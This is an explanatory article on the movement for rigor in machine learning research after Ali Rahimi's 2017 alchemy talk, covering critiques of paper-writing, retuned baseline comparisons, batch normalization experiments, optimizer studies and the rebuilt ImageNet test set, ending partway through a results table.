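# The push for rigor in machine learning after Ali Rahimi's alchemy talk

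## The alchemy talk and "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship"

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which people build programs by fitting them to data instead of writing the rules by hand. Its most successful technique since about 2012 has been deep learning, which uses neural networks, mathematical functions with many layers and often millions of adjustable numbers. Deep learning brought large gains in image recognition, translation and game playing, and the field grew quickly, but researchers often could not explain why a method worked. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, made this complaint at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences (renamed NeurIPS a year later), and said that machine learning had become alchemy. Over the next few years other researchers criticised the writing in machine learning papers, reran published comparisons on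 fairer terms, rebuilt the test data of a famous dataset and changed conferences' requirements for authors.

A benchmark is a fixed dataset with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare methods. They train a program on one part of the data and measure its accuracy on a test set, examples kept out of training. Before training, they choose hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step), usually by trying several values and keeping the best. A new method has to beat a baseline, the existing method it competes with, and the comparison is fair only if researchers tune the baseline as carefully as the new method. When a new system contains several changes, researchers can run an ablation study, removing or altering the changes one at a time to see which of them produce the gain.

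Test scores can mislead in two ways. If many groups choose their methods by results on the same test set, scores may gradually rise without real improvement, which researchers call adaptive overfitting. A program may also do worse on a second test set because the data in that set differ systematically from the data in the first, which is called distribution shift. Reproducibility means getting similar results again with the same data and the same code or analysis, while replication means testing the same claim on newly collected data.

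### The talk and LeCun's reply

Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, of the University of California, Berkeley, had won the conference's Test of Time award for their 2007 paper. Rahimi used the acceptance talk, which the two wrote together, to examine how the field had changed since. He conceded that alchemy "worked", because alchemists invented metallurgy, textile dyes and glassmaking, but they also believed that they could turn base metals into gold. He thought alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service, but he wanted systems that govern health care and public debate to rest on verifiable knowledge.

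Rahimi told the audience that the field had already "become reproducible", though people often remember the talk as a complaint about reproducibility. A researcher can rerun somebody else's code, get the same score, and still not know why the method works. In the *Science* article *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, Hutson (2018) also distinguished the alchemy problem from the reproducibility problem and from the difficulty of explaining how a program reached a particular conclusion.

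Rahimi mainly wanted better experiments, though he is also commonly misread as wanting more theory. The following week, he and Recht wrote in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that "the most important part of rigor is better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They complained that empiricism in machine learning had come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until something worked. They wanted it to mean what it means to an experimental physicist, who runs controlled experiments to explain a complicated system. Rigor in their sense therefore means simple experiments and simple theorems that explain why a method works.

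They also took some things back. Rahimi had used "rigor police" to mean an inner voice that holds one's own arguments to a higher standard, but many listeners took it as a threat. One of the talk's examples of unstable training turned out to be an ordinary software bug. A change in rounding had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero.

Yann LeCun of Facebook, a pioneer of neural networks, objected publicly, and Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) had covered the dispute by 12 December. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison with alchemy insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that useful inventions nearly always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the airplane before aerodynamics. His explanation was that theorists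 prefer simple phenomena and take up a complex one only when it has practical importance. He also thought the complaint was dangerous. By his account, researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, even though they worked well in practice, because nobody could guarantee that their training would converge. He said that if Rahimi was unhappy with the state of understanding, he should work on improving it.

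In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches were important and said the problem was pedagogy. He wrote that people like LeCun had run more experiments than almost anyone and had built good intuitions. Newcomers saw magic because experts talked about entire models and rarely about their small building blocks. He asked the experts for simple experiments and simple theorems that would teach everyone else.

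LeCun's history, with its account of the lost decade, is a good argument against making inventors wait for a theory, but a weaker one against what Rahimi and Recht asked for. They said explicitly that they did not want innovation to slow down, and a controlled experiment does not require a theory first. The remaining dispute was about how much explanation inventors owe everyone else.

### Four patterns in published papers

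In July 2018 two younger researchers, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, moved the argument from the conference stage to the published literature. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, which they wrote for a debates workshop at ICML, another of the field's large conferences, describes four patterns and illustrates each with short examples. They chose the examples mostly from their own papers and those of established researchers, to avoid exposing students who could not easily answer back.

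One pattern is presenting speculation as explanation. Papers can include intuitions, but readers take them for established knowledge unless they are marked as guesses. Lipton and Steinhardt praise the paper that introduced dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The paper speculates at length about a likeness to sexual reproduction, but only in a section headed "Motivation". The main bad example is batch normalization, discussed below.

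Authors also fail to identify where their gains come from. They propose several changes together without an ablation study, which leaves readers believing that all the changes are necessary. Lipton and Steinhardt point to a 2018 study in which an old type of network, once properly tuned, beat newer designs. Careful checking can also reveal flaws in the benchmark itself. Danqi Chen, Jason Bolton and Christopher Manning examined a test of "reading comprehension" on news stories and found that a single sentence was enough to answer 73 percent of the questions. Only 2 percent needed several sentences, and the remaining 25 percent were ambiguous or contained errors. Simpler programs then outperformed the complicated ones others had built for the task.

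"Troubling Trends" calls its third pattern "mathiness," a word it borrows from the economist Paul Romer. The term describes writing that mixes mathematics and prose so loosely that claims shift between formal and informal meanings, with equations that impress more than they clarify. Its best-known example is the paper that introduced Adam, a very widely used training algorithm. That paper reported strong experimental results on neural networks and added a theorem about convergence on convex problems, which have no false low points for an algorithm to get stuck in. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem had little bearing on the use that made Adam popular. Sashank Reddi and colleagues later showed that the proof was also incorrect.

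The last pattern, misuse of language, takes three forms. Some technical terms have everyday meanings that imply claims nobody has argued for, such as "curiosity" for a training technique, or "dermatologist-level" for a program that sorts photographs of skin lesions drawn from the same source as its training data. Other terms already had a precise meaning. "Deconvolution" meant reversing a particular mathematical operation, but deep learning researchers began to use it for a different operation. Still others are what the computer scientist Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, which pack several meanings together. "Generalization" can mean doing well on held-out examples from the same source or doing well in the wider world, and a reader who confuses the two will overrate the program.

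Lipton and Steinhardt criticize their own work throughout. Steinhardt had claimed in print that high-dimensional data give an attacker more room, without measuring this in an experiment, and had included a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" in a paper where it had limited relevance. Lipton had named a technique "fear" and misused the term "generative model". He also recalls that early in his doctorate, an experienced colleague advised him to add more equations to a paper because reviewers would find it more convincing.

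That anecdote fits the causes Lipton and Steinhardt suggest, though they say they are speculating. They suspect that strong results had come to excuse weak arguments. They also suggest that the number of papers had outgrown the supply of experienced reviewers, and that tired or inexperienced reviewers may ask for novelty and let a spurious theorem pass. The third cause they suggest is that press coverage and investors' money rewarded claims of human-like ability.

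"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" advises authors to ask what worked and why, as well as how well it worked. They should analyse errors, run ablations and check whether results survive a change of hyperparameters or dataset. They should publish only explanations they would rely on when building a system. Reviewers should ask whether they would have accepted the paper if its authors had done a worse job. For example, a paper that reports a gain from one simple idea, along with two negative results, should be judged more favourably than one that gets the same gain by combining three ideas without ablations. The paper also calls for more surveys that strip out exaggerated claims and more room at conferences for critical writing.

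Readers of early drafts objected that a faster, messier literature might make more progress overall, that high standards might keep out unusual ideas, and that different people could do the inventing and the explaining. Lipton and Steinhardt agreed that these points had merit, but replied that most of their advice takes a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing, and that authors should set it aside when following it would keep an idea from appearing.

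### Batch normalization, from speculation to experiment

*Batch Normalization* (2015), by Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, introduced a technique that comes up throughout the dispute. Networks train on small batches of examples. For each quantity inside the network, the technique subtracts the batch average, divides by the standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts the result by two amounts learned in training. With it, a leading image classifier reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps.

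Ioffe and Szegedy credited this to a reduction in "internal covariate shift". As the early layers of a network change during training, the distribution of inputs to the later layers changes too, and normalization was supposed to stabilize it. Rahimi asked in his talk what internal covariate shift was, what evidence there was that the technique reduced it, and why reducing it should speed up training. He had also meant to say that batch normalization works amazingly well in practice, but he panicked on stage and forgot. Lipton and Steinhardt noted that the 2015 paper never gives a way to measure the change in distribution, so readers cannot tell whether the claim is true. In statistics, "covariate shift" also already meant a change in the inputs while the rule linking them to the labels stays the same.

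Others had nevertheless repeated the explanation as fact. One 2015 paper called it "well known" that the problem made deep networks hard to train. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credited Ioffe and Szegedy with having "identified an important problem" and proposed another technique to address it.

Within months of the talk, four MIT researchers tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar, Tsipras et al., 2018). They trained an image classifier without batch normalization, with it, and with it plus random noise added after each normalization step. The noise had a non-zero average and its distribution changed at every training step, so the inputs to each layer shifted constantly. If batch normalization helped by keeping layer inputs steady, the noisy version should have lost the benefit. Instead, it trained almost as well as the ordinary batch-normalized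 network and much better than the plain one, even though its inputs were less stable than the plain network's. The same amount of noise stopped the plain network from training at all.

A defender could say that this experiment used the wrong measure of shift. Santurkar and colleagues therefore tried a second definition, closer to how training works. Training follows the gradient, the slope of the loss (the error that training reduces) with respect to the network's adjustable numbers. For layer $i$ at step $t$ they measured

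$$\lVert G_{t,i} - G'_{t,i} \rVert_2,$$

where $G_{t,i}$ is the layer's gradient before the preceding layers update and $G'_{t,i}$ is its gradient afterwards. A large difference means that the other layers have changed the problem this layer was solving. Batch normalization often made the difference larger. In a 25-layer network with only linear layers, the plain version had almost no shift by this measure, while with batch normalization the two gradients were nearly uncorrelated. The normalized network still trained far better.

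Their own explanation is that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, so that the gradient at one point remains a good guide a little further on and training can take larger steps. Early in training, gradients along the direction of travel were more predictable by close to two orders of magnitude. They also proved a bound for a single normalization layer added to a network:

$$\lVert \nabla_{y_j}\hat{L} \rVert^2 \le \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma_j^2}\left( \lVert \nabla_{y_j}L \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{m}\langle \mathbf{1}, \nabla_{y_j}L\rangle^2 - \frac{1}{m}\langle \nabla_{y_j}L, \hat{y}_j\rangle^2 \right)$$

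Here $L$ is the loss without normalization and $\hat{L}$ is the loss with it. $y_j$ is one output of the layer across a batch of $m$ examples, $\hat{y}_j$ is its normalized version, $\sigma_j$ is its standard deviation and $\gamma$ is the rescaling factor. The two subtracted terms are never negative, so the normalized loss is less steep unless $\gamma$ is large compared with $\sigma_j$.

The evidence against the old explanation is stronger than the evidence for the new one. The noise experiment tests the old explanation about as directly as possible, by keeping the technique and removing the stability that supposedly made it work, though the reported tests covered only two kinds of network. The evidence for smoothness consists of measurements, bounds and the finding that several other normalization schemes also smooth the loss and train about as well. None of it isolates smoothness the way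 the noise experiment isolated stability. Still, the work was close to what Rahimi had asked for, a simple experiment and a fairly simple theorem about a technique that nearly everyone used.

In 2025 batch normalization won its own Test of Time award, from ICML. The recording of the award talk, ICML's *Batch Normalization* (2025), is subtitled "the right, the wrong, and the unexpected". According to a viewer's notes, *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), Ioffe reviewed the later research for and against the proposed explanations for why it works. The abstract on the award page for Ioffe and Szegedy's *Batch Normalization* still gives the original explanation.

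### How common the patterns are

The examples in "Troubling Trends" prove that the four patterns exist, in some cases in papers with thousands of citations. They don't show how common the patterns are, because Lipton and Steinhardt picked them to make a point. They also don't establish a trend, despite the title, and the paper says only that its authors "speculate" that the patterns are on the rise. Its historical notes give some reason for doubt. In 1976 Drew McDermott had already criticised AI researchers for suggestive names and unmarked speculation, and in 1988 Paul Cohen and Adele Howe were urging them to ask why their systems worked.

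Later researchers have measured parts of the problem, and have made the most progress on language. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, blanked out words such as "model" or "algorithm" in about 600,000 computer science and statistics abstracts from 2007 to 2023, then used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" fitted the gap better than "it". Human-like wording became more common over the period, and machine learning was the only one of the ten largest subject categories in which it rose. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, found that among papers on large language models, the share of abstracts with at least one sentence with such wording rose from just over 40 percent in January 2023 to 48 percent in December 2024. This supports the 2018 suspicion for one kind of misused language. The measure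 is crude, though, because "learn" is among the verbs typical of high-scoring sentences, and few readers of a machine learning paper would find it misleading.

For mathematics, the closest available figures are counts of errors. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 published papers. It flagged an average of 3.8 mistakes per NeurIPS paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025, and 54 percent of all the mistakes it flagged were in mathematics or formulas. Human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 flagged mistakes they reviewed, and the checker caught 60 percent of the errors the researchers planted as a test. Such a checker might catch the faulty Adam proof, but it would miss another form of mathiness, a correct theorem that has nothing to do with the paper's claims. Equations are not in themselves a bad sign, since *Research Reproducibility as a Survival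 Analysis* (2020) found that papers with a moderate number of them, up to about five per page, took less time to reproduce than papers with none.

Reviewers' tastes may also have changed. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, studied 124,615 reviews from ICLR, a third large conference. Abstracts with more long general-purpose words tended to get higher scores in 2018, but by 2025 this association had disappeared. In machine reviews of the same papers, all generated in early 2025, such words were associated with higher scores about equally for every submission year, which suggests that the human reviewers had changed and not just the papers. These results don't show whether reviewers still reward equations, as Lipton's colleague believed they did.

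Evidence on the other two patterns is thinner. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, built a tool that scores how far a claim goes beyond its paper's evidence, using 10,641 claims from 872 papers. They kept only papers whose reviewers had all given the same score, so the collection is not a random sample of the literature. *Position* (2026), a small audit of research that tries to explain neural networks from their internal workings, found that authors made causal claims without a section stating the assumptions behind them. The audit used a deliberately selected sample and does not estimate how common the problem is. On the sources of gains, *AblationBench* (2025) reports that 48 percent of ICLR submissions from 2023 to 2025 had at least one review that mentioned ablations. This figure reflects reviewers' interest and does not measure how many authors ran good ablations.

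### The people behind the papers

Many of the critics knew each other's work, though they had no common organisation or programme. Recht co-wrote the talk and later the study that rebuilt the ImageNet test set. Santurkar and colleagues cite the talk and thank both Rahimi and Recht for comments on a draft. Lipton and Steinhardt cite the MIT experiment in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) and thank Rahimi in the acknowledgments. They also thank Ioffe, whose explanation of batch normalization they criticise in the paper, and Moritz Hardt. By Rahimi's account, Hardt had told him a year before the talk that if he disliked the state of the field, he should fix it.

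After the alchemy talk, Rahimi wrote a position paper, "Winner's Curse?", with D. Sculley, Jasper Snoek and Alex Wiltschko. The four presented it at ICLR in the spring of 2018, moving from the complaint about alchemy to a request for careful tuning and ablations. *Avoiding a Tragedy of the Commons in the Peer Review Process* (2019) cites both "Winner's Curse?" and "Troubling Trends".

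## Testing published gains with tuned baselines and ablations

Before Rahimi's talk in December 2017, three groups had rerun published comparisons of language models, image generators and programs that learn by trial and error, all busy areas of machine learning. The critics relied heavily on these studies. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* gives examples of authors overstating what they know, but a controlled comparison can show that a particular reported gain came from something other than the new method.

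### Three studies from 2017

A language model predicts the next word of a text. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared three designs. The oldest was the LSTM, a network from 1997 that carries a memory from word to word. The other two, both from 2016, were the recurrent highway network and a design that a computer had found by automated search. The papers introducing these two had reported better scores than the LSTM's. Melis and colleagues gave all three the same number of adjustable parameters and used the same automatic tuner to choose their hyperparameters. The tuner ran about 1,500 trials for one LSTM.

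They scored the models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. The retuned models in the table have 24 million parameters, and the earlier ones have 24 to 28 million.

| Design | Penn Treebank, earlier published score | Penn Treebank, retuned | Wikitext-2, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
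| Design found by automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

On Penn Treebank, the LSTM moved from last place to first. Even an LSTM with 10 million parameters scored 59.6, while the automated design's best published score was 62.4, with 54 million. On Wikitext-2, an LSTM with settings chosen for Penn Treebank scored 76.3, and tuning it on Wikitext-2 itself lowered the score to 65.9, a bigger change than the gap between the best and worst designs. On a third dataset, the LSTM and the highway network nearly tied, and neither matched the best published result, probably because Melis and colleagues trained for only about a tenth as long.

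Ablations showed that two details, which any of the three designs could use, made more difference than the choice of design. Perplexity on Penn Treebank rose from 58.3 to 63.2 when the best LSTM no longer shared its word representations between input and output, and to 64.5 without one form of dropout.

Melis and colleagues retrained their best models from new random starting points and concluded that a perplexity gap of 1.0 was reliable. They could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs. But a separate group working at the same time also beat the newer designs with a well-tuned plain LSTM, in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017), so a quirk in one laboratory's code is unlikely to explain the result.

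In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven variants of the generative adversarial network (GAN) on four sets of images. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other, one to generate images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. For each variant on each set, they tried 100 random combinations of hyperparameters, then retrained the best combination 50 times. Their main score, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how far the statistics of the generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

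No variant won everywhere, and a weaker variant with many tuning trials could beat a stronger one with few. Lucic and colleagues concluded that improvements may come more from computation and tuning than from new algorithms, and they found no evidence that any variant consistently beat a version from the original 2014 GAN paper. Their results are less even than this suggests. On photographs of celebrities, one newer variant averaged 30.0 against 55.0 for the 2014 version (lower is better), but on handwritten digits it averaged 20.3 against 6.8. Another, the Wasserstein GAN, had a better average than the 2014 version on all four datasets, although the difference on the digits was only 0.1, well within the variation between runs. The study gives good reason to distrust comparisons of single best scores, but it does not show that the variants are equally good. It also used essentially one network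 architecture and fairly simple images.

In reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good actions, results can also change a lot even when the method stays the same. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, studied four algorithms that control simulated robots. They ran one of them, TRPO, ten times on a running task, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed so much that a statistical test gave p = 0.0016, and a reader could easily have taken them for two different algorithms. Some papers at the time averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best few. This experiment shows that an average of five runs can mislead, but a single split of ten runs can't show how often that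 happens.

The choice of code mattered too. With the same settings, three public implementations of TRPO averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points on the running task. A researcher who used the weakest as a baseline could report a large gain without improving anything. Rankings also depended on the task. Of the four algorithms, DDPG came first at running and last at swimming. Henderson and colleagues advised researchers to check that a baseline reaches its originally published score, to use many seeds and significance tests, and to report every hyperparameter.

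### The five standards in "Winner's Curse?"

In "Winner's Curse?", Sculley, Snoek, Rahimi and Wiltschko turned findings like these into advice. They worried that rigor had not kept pace with the speed of empirical progress, and they proposed five standards. Authors should tune all their models, including the baselines. They should break results down by slices of the data, because a better average can hide worse results on some kinds of example. They should ablate every change they make, run sanity checks, and report at least one negative result, so that readers learn where the method stops helping. (In one place the paper credits the LSTM result to Henderson and colleagues, but it belongs to Melis and colleagues.)

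### Why unequal tuning creates false gains

Economists use "winner's curse" for the tendency of the highest bidder at an auction to overpay, since the highest bid often comes from whoever overestimated the value most. Picking the best of many scores has a similar effect. Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, gave a formula for the best score that a researcher should expect after $n$ randomly chosen tuning trials:

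$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\left(P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\right)$$

Here $V$ is the score from one trial and $V_n^*$ is the best of $n$. The first term in the brackets is the probability that all $n$ trials score $v$ or less, and the second is the probability that they all score less than $v$. The difference is the probability that the best score is exactly $v$.

Suppose a method scores 70, 71, 72, 73 or 74, depending on its settings, and each score is equally likely. With one trial, the expected score is 72.0. With two trials, the probability that both miss 74 is $(4/5)^2 = 0.64$, so the best score is 74 with probability 0.36. Doing the same for the other scores gives an expected best of 72.8. With five trials, the expected best is 73.6. A researcher who gives a new method five trials and the baseline only one will report an average gain of 1.6 points even if the two methods are identical.

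Such a gain can mislead in two ways. If some settings really are better, the tuned model is better too, and the mistake is to credit the new method. If the scores differ only by luck, the winner's score will tend to fall in a rerun. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to help evolve reinforcement learning algorithms, gives an example of the second. The researchers selected the best of many candidate programs and evaluated them again, and scores fell slightly on seven of nine tasks. The number of runs made a larger difference in another comparison, where the same program averaged −178.6 over three seeds and −144.9 over ten because each run either reached the goal or failed completely.

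Researchers can use the formula without running new experiments, because they already have the scores from tuning. *Show Your Work* applied it to two programs that classify film reviews by sentiment. With fewer than about ten trials, logistic regression had the higher expected score, and with more trials a neural network overtook it. Readers would miss this if a paper reported only the winner. The same study sampled 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that none reported all the information it recommended about tuning and computation.

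The formula assumes that the probability of each score is known, but researchers have only the scores from the trials they ran. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that using the observed frequencies instead makes the estimate too low on average whenever $n$ is greater than one and the scores vary, because the calculation can count the same trial twice. If five trials score 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74, for example, the formula gives 72.8 for the best of two, but the average over all ten pairs of different trials is 73.0. Tang and colleagues proposed using this second calculation, which is unbiased. In a simulation based on real tuning results, they found a case in which the original estimate led to the wrong choice between two classifiers. They also showed that a common method for calculating 95 percent confidence intervals for the expected best score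 produced intervals that contained the true value only about 70 percent of the time with 20 trials. The intervals of Lucic and colleagues have the same problem.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, who had proposed the original formula, replied a year later in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021). They ran 100 trials for each of two text classifiers and repeatedly drew between 15 and 30 of them, to simulate a researcher who could run fewer trials. The unbiased estimate gave the worse classifier the higher score more often than two biased estimates did. In this test $n$ equalled the number of trials drawn, which makes the unbiased estimate the highest observed score, so one lucky trial can decide it. The biased estimates also give some weight to lower scores, so they vary less. The experiment covered only one pair of classifiers, so it does not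 settle which estimate is best in general. Both teams accept that tuning has an effect, but they disagree about how to estimate it.

### How widely the failures recur

*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 papers and found weak baselines and unequal tuning in many fields. In recommender systems, well-tuned matrix factorization, an old technique, beat all the newer methods in the comparison. In information retrieval, a method from 2004 beat every neural approach developed through 2019. In metric learning, where programs learn to judge how similar two items are, most of the apparent progress came from better underlying networks and more tuning.

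The review also describes an ablation that corrected a well-known claim. PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, includes several small coding improvements over its predecessor, TRPO. Without them, PPO performs worse than a version of TRPO that has them. PPO performs better than TRPO when both have them or both lack them, so the new algorithm helps, but less than the coding improvements do.

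Liao and colleagues selected 107 papers that analyse how researchers evaluate machine learning in a particular area. Researchers tend to write such papers when they suspect that something is wrong, so the selection shows that the same failures occur in many fields, but not how common they are in ordinary papers. Liao and colleagues also took a random sample of 140 papers from four conferences, 103 of which used benchmarks, but they used it only to count datasets and scoring measures. More than 65 percent of those papers tested on three datasets or fewer.

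The problem is also older than deep learning. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* cites a 2009 study of information retrieval by Armstrong and co-authors, who found that researchers kept reporting gains over the same weak baselines, so a long series of reported improvements added little cumulative improvement.

### The cost of ablations

Careful comparisons require a lot of computing time. Repeating the experiments of Lucic and colleagues would take about 6.85 years on a single graphics processor of the time. Melis and colleagues warned that controlling for tuning as carefully in machine translation would take far more computation, because the standard datasets are much larger.

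Lipton and Steinhardt themselves give the best example for critics of strict standards. By their account, the 2012 paper that made deep learning famous with its breakthrough on the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark combined several techniques without ablation studies, and some of those techniques later turned out to be unnecessary. But they considered the result so important, and the experiments so expensive, that ablations were perhaps not worth the delay to the field.

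"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" argues that the loose habits of 2018 were often a consequence of deep learning's success, not a cause. Many of the papers behind that success reported careful experiments on subjects such as hyperparameter search and the behavior of activation functions. The paper concedes that ablations are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and that limited computing power can make them impractical.

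The 2012 case is a good argument for publishing a very large gain before anyone has explained it, since other researchers can do the ablations later. It is a much weaker argument for doing the same with a gain of one or two points, which extra tuning alone could produce. Lipton and Steinhardt's estimate of "a few extra days" of experiments is optimistic for today's largest models, which nobody can afford to train hundreds of times. Researchers therefore usually test new methods on small models and hope that the gains carry over.

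### Optimizers for language models

An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters during training. For years most developers of large language models have used AdamW, a descendant of Adam, although many papers have claimed that newer optimizers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. These claims matter because pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, can account for most of the cost of training. It made up more than 95 percent of that cost for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.

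Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer separately, adjusting one hyperparameter at a time until changes stopped helping. For the largest models, they extrapolated the settings from smaller ones. They trained on one to eight times the amount of text suggested by a common guideline, which is about 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter.

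Many of the earlier papers had used a weak baseline. Changing only AdamW's learning rate in a widely copied recipe made a small model train up to twice as fast, which matched the speedup claimed for many of the new optimizers. Using the same settings for every optimizer was also unfair, because even similar optimizers can need very different values. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the speedup from the best ones fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Rankings could also flip late in training, so comparisons of half-trained models were misleading.

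The gains were therefore real but much smaller than advertised. It is less certain which alternative is best. Wen and colleagues found that Muon, an optimizer that treats a network's parameters as matrices instead of adjusting each number separately, beat another called Mars. Semenov and colleagues, working at the same time, found the reverse. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment, and some of it to differences in tuning. Two careful comparisons can thus reach different rankings if they test different conditions.

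*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again found that Muon needed about 10 percent less training than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. It also introduced a variant, MuonH, whose advantage of 20 to 30 percent grew during training. At 8 billion parameters MuonH still finished ahead of AdamW, but the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, so this is weaker evidence than the tuned comparisons at smaller sizes.

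These figures count training text, not training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon had lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons on equal amounts of data. Measured by training time, Muon still led on image models, but AdamW led on language models because the standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time. Better code can reduce this overhead to less than 10 percent, according to Wen and colleagues, but even that could cancel much of Muon's advantage where the advantage is only about 10 percent. Limited tuning also hurt Muon more in the 2026 paper. A single randomly chosen setting had an expected shortfall from the best available one of 13.66 percent for Muon and 7.52 percent for AdamW.

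### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Reinforcement learning has also become a common way to improve language models at mathematics and other problems with checkable answers. Some comparisons in this area have been unfair in a way that resembles unequal tuning. Researchers often count a question as solved if any of several attempts is correct. A model with a 20 percent chance of solving a question on each attempt has about a 67 percent chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. As *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) points out, giving the newly trained model more attempts than the original creates an apparent gain in reasoning. Small tests also add noise, because one extra correct answer on a 30-question test raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

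The same paper reports that several prominent gains shrank or disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested them with equal numbers of attempts, the same settings and several random seeds (*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, 2025).

Some gains do persist across repeated runs. In *SD-Search* (2026), researchers trained a small language model to look up information while answering questions, then retrained it and two competing systems with five random seeds each. Their system answered 42.8 percent of questions correctly on average, while one competitor averaged 40.4 percent and scored lower on every seed. The other competitor averaged 42.9 percent, effectively a tie. The researchers were testing their own method, and they cautioned that five seeds is a modest number and that they had not run formal significance tests.

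## Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

Even when methods are tuned equally, a comparison can mislead if researchers have been choosing methods on the same test images for years. By 2019 researchers had competed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the most widely used image-recognition benchmarks, for almost a decade, and many had tuned their hyperparameters directly on the test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and two colleagues (2019) tested whether the leading models could recognize objects in general or had come to fit those particular images. Recht, who was Rahimi's co-author on the alchemy talk, and his colleagues built new test sets and ran the old models on them.

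### New images from the old sources

CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships, while ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes. For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues took new pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection the originals came from, and matched the keywords behind each class. Paid students had labeled the original images, so two graduate students on the team labeled the new ones under the same instructions. For ImageNet, the team searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for images from around the same period as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then saw a grid of 48 images with a description of a class and selected the ones that belonged to it, much as workers had for the original dataset.

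The new sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues kept them small because the original creators might have already taken the easier pictures. An earlier version of the study, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), covered only CIFAR-10. The 2019 version tested more than 30 models on CIFAR-10 and more than 60 on ImageNet, ranging from methods that predate deep learning to the best networks of 2018.

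### Three possible causes of a lower score

If a model scores lower on the new images, the drop has three possible parts. In terms of accuracy, they are

$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'})$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are the original and new test sets, and $D$ and $D'$ are the much larger populations of images they represent.

The adaptivity gap, $A_S - A_D$, is how much the original test set overstates the model's accuracy because researchers chose the model for its score on those images. The distribution gap, $A_D - A_{D'}$, comes from systematic differences between the two populations, such as harder pictures in the new one. The generalization gap, $A_{D'} - A_{S'}$, is ordinary sampling error, because nobody had tuned a model on the new images. For 10,000 images, it is at most about one percentage point either way at 95 percent confidence.

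Nobody can measure $A_D$ directly, so a single model's drop in score cannot distinguish overfitting from harder pictures. Testing many models helps because adaptive overfitting should be worse in later models, which come after more rounds of tuning on the same images. A plot of new scores against old ones should then flatten towards the top. In the extreme case, recent models would keep improving on the old test set but make no progress on the new one.

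### Lower scores in nearly the same order

Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
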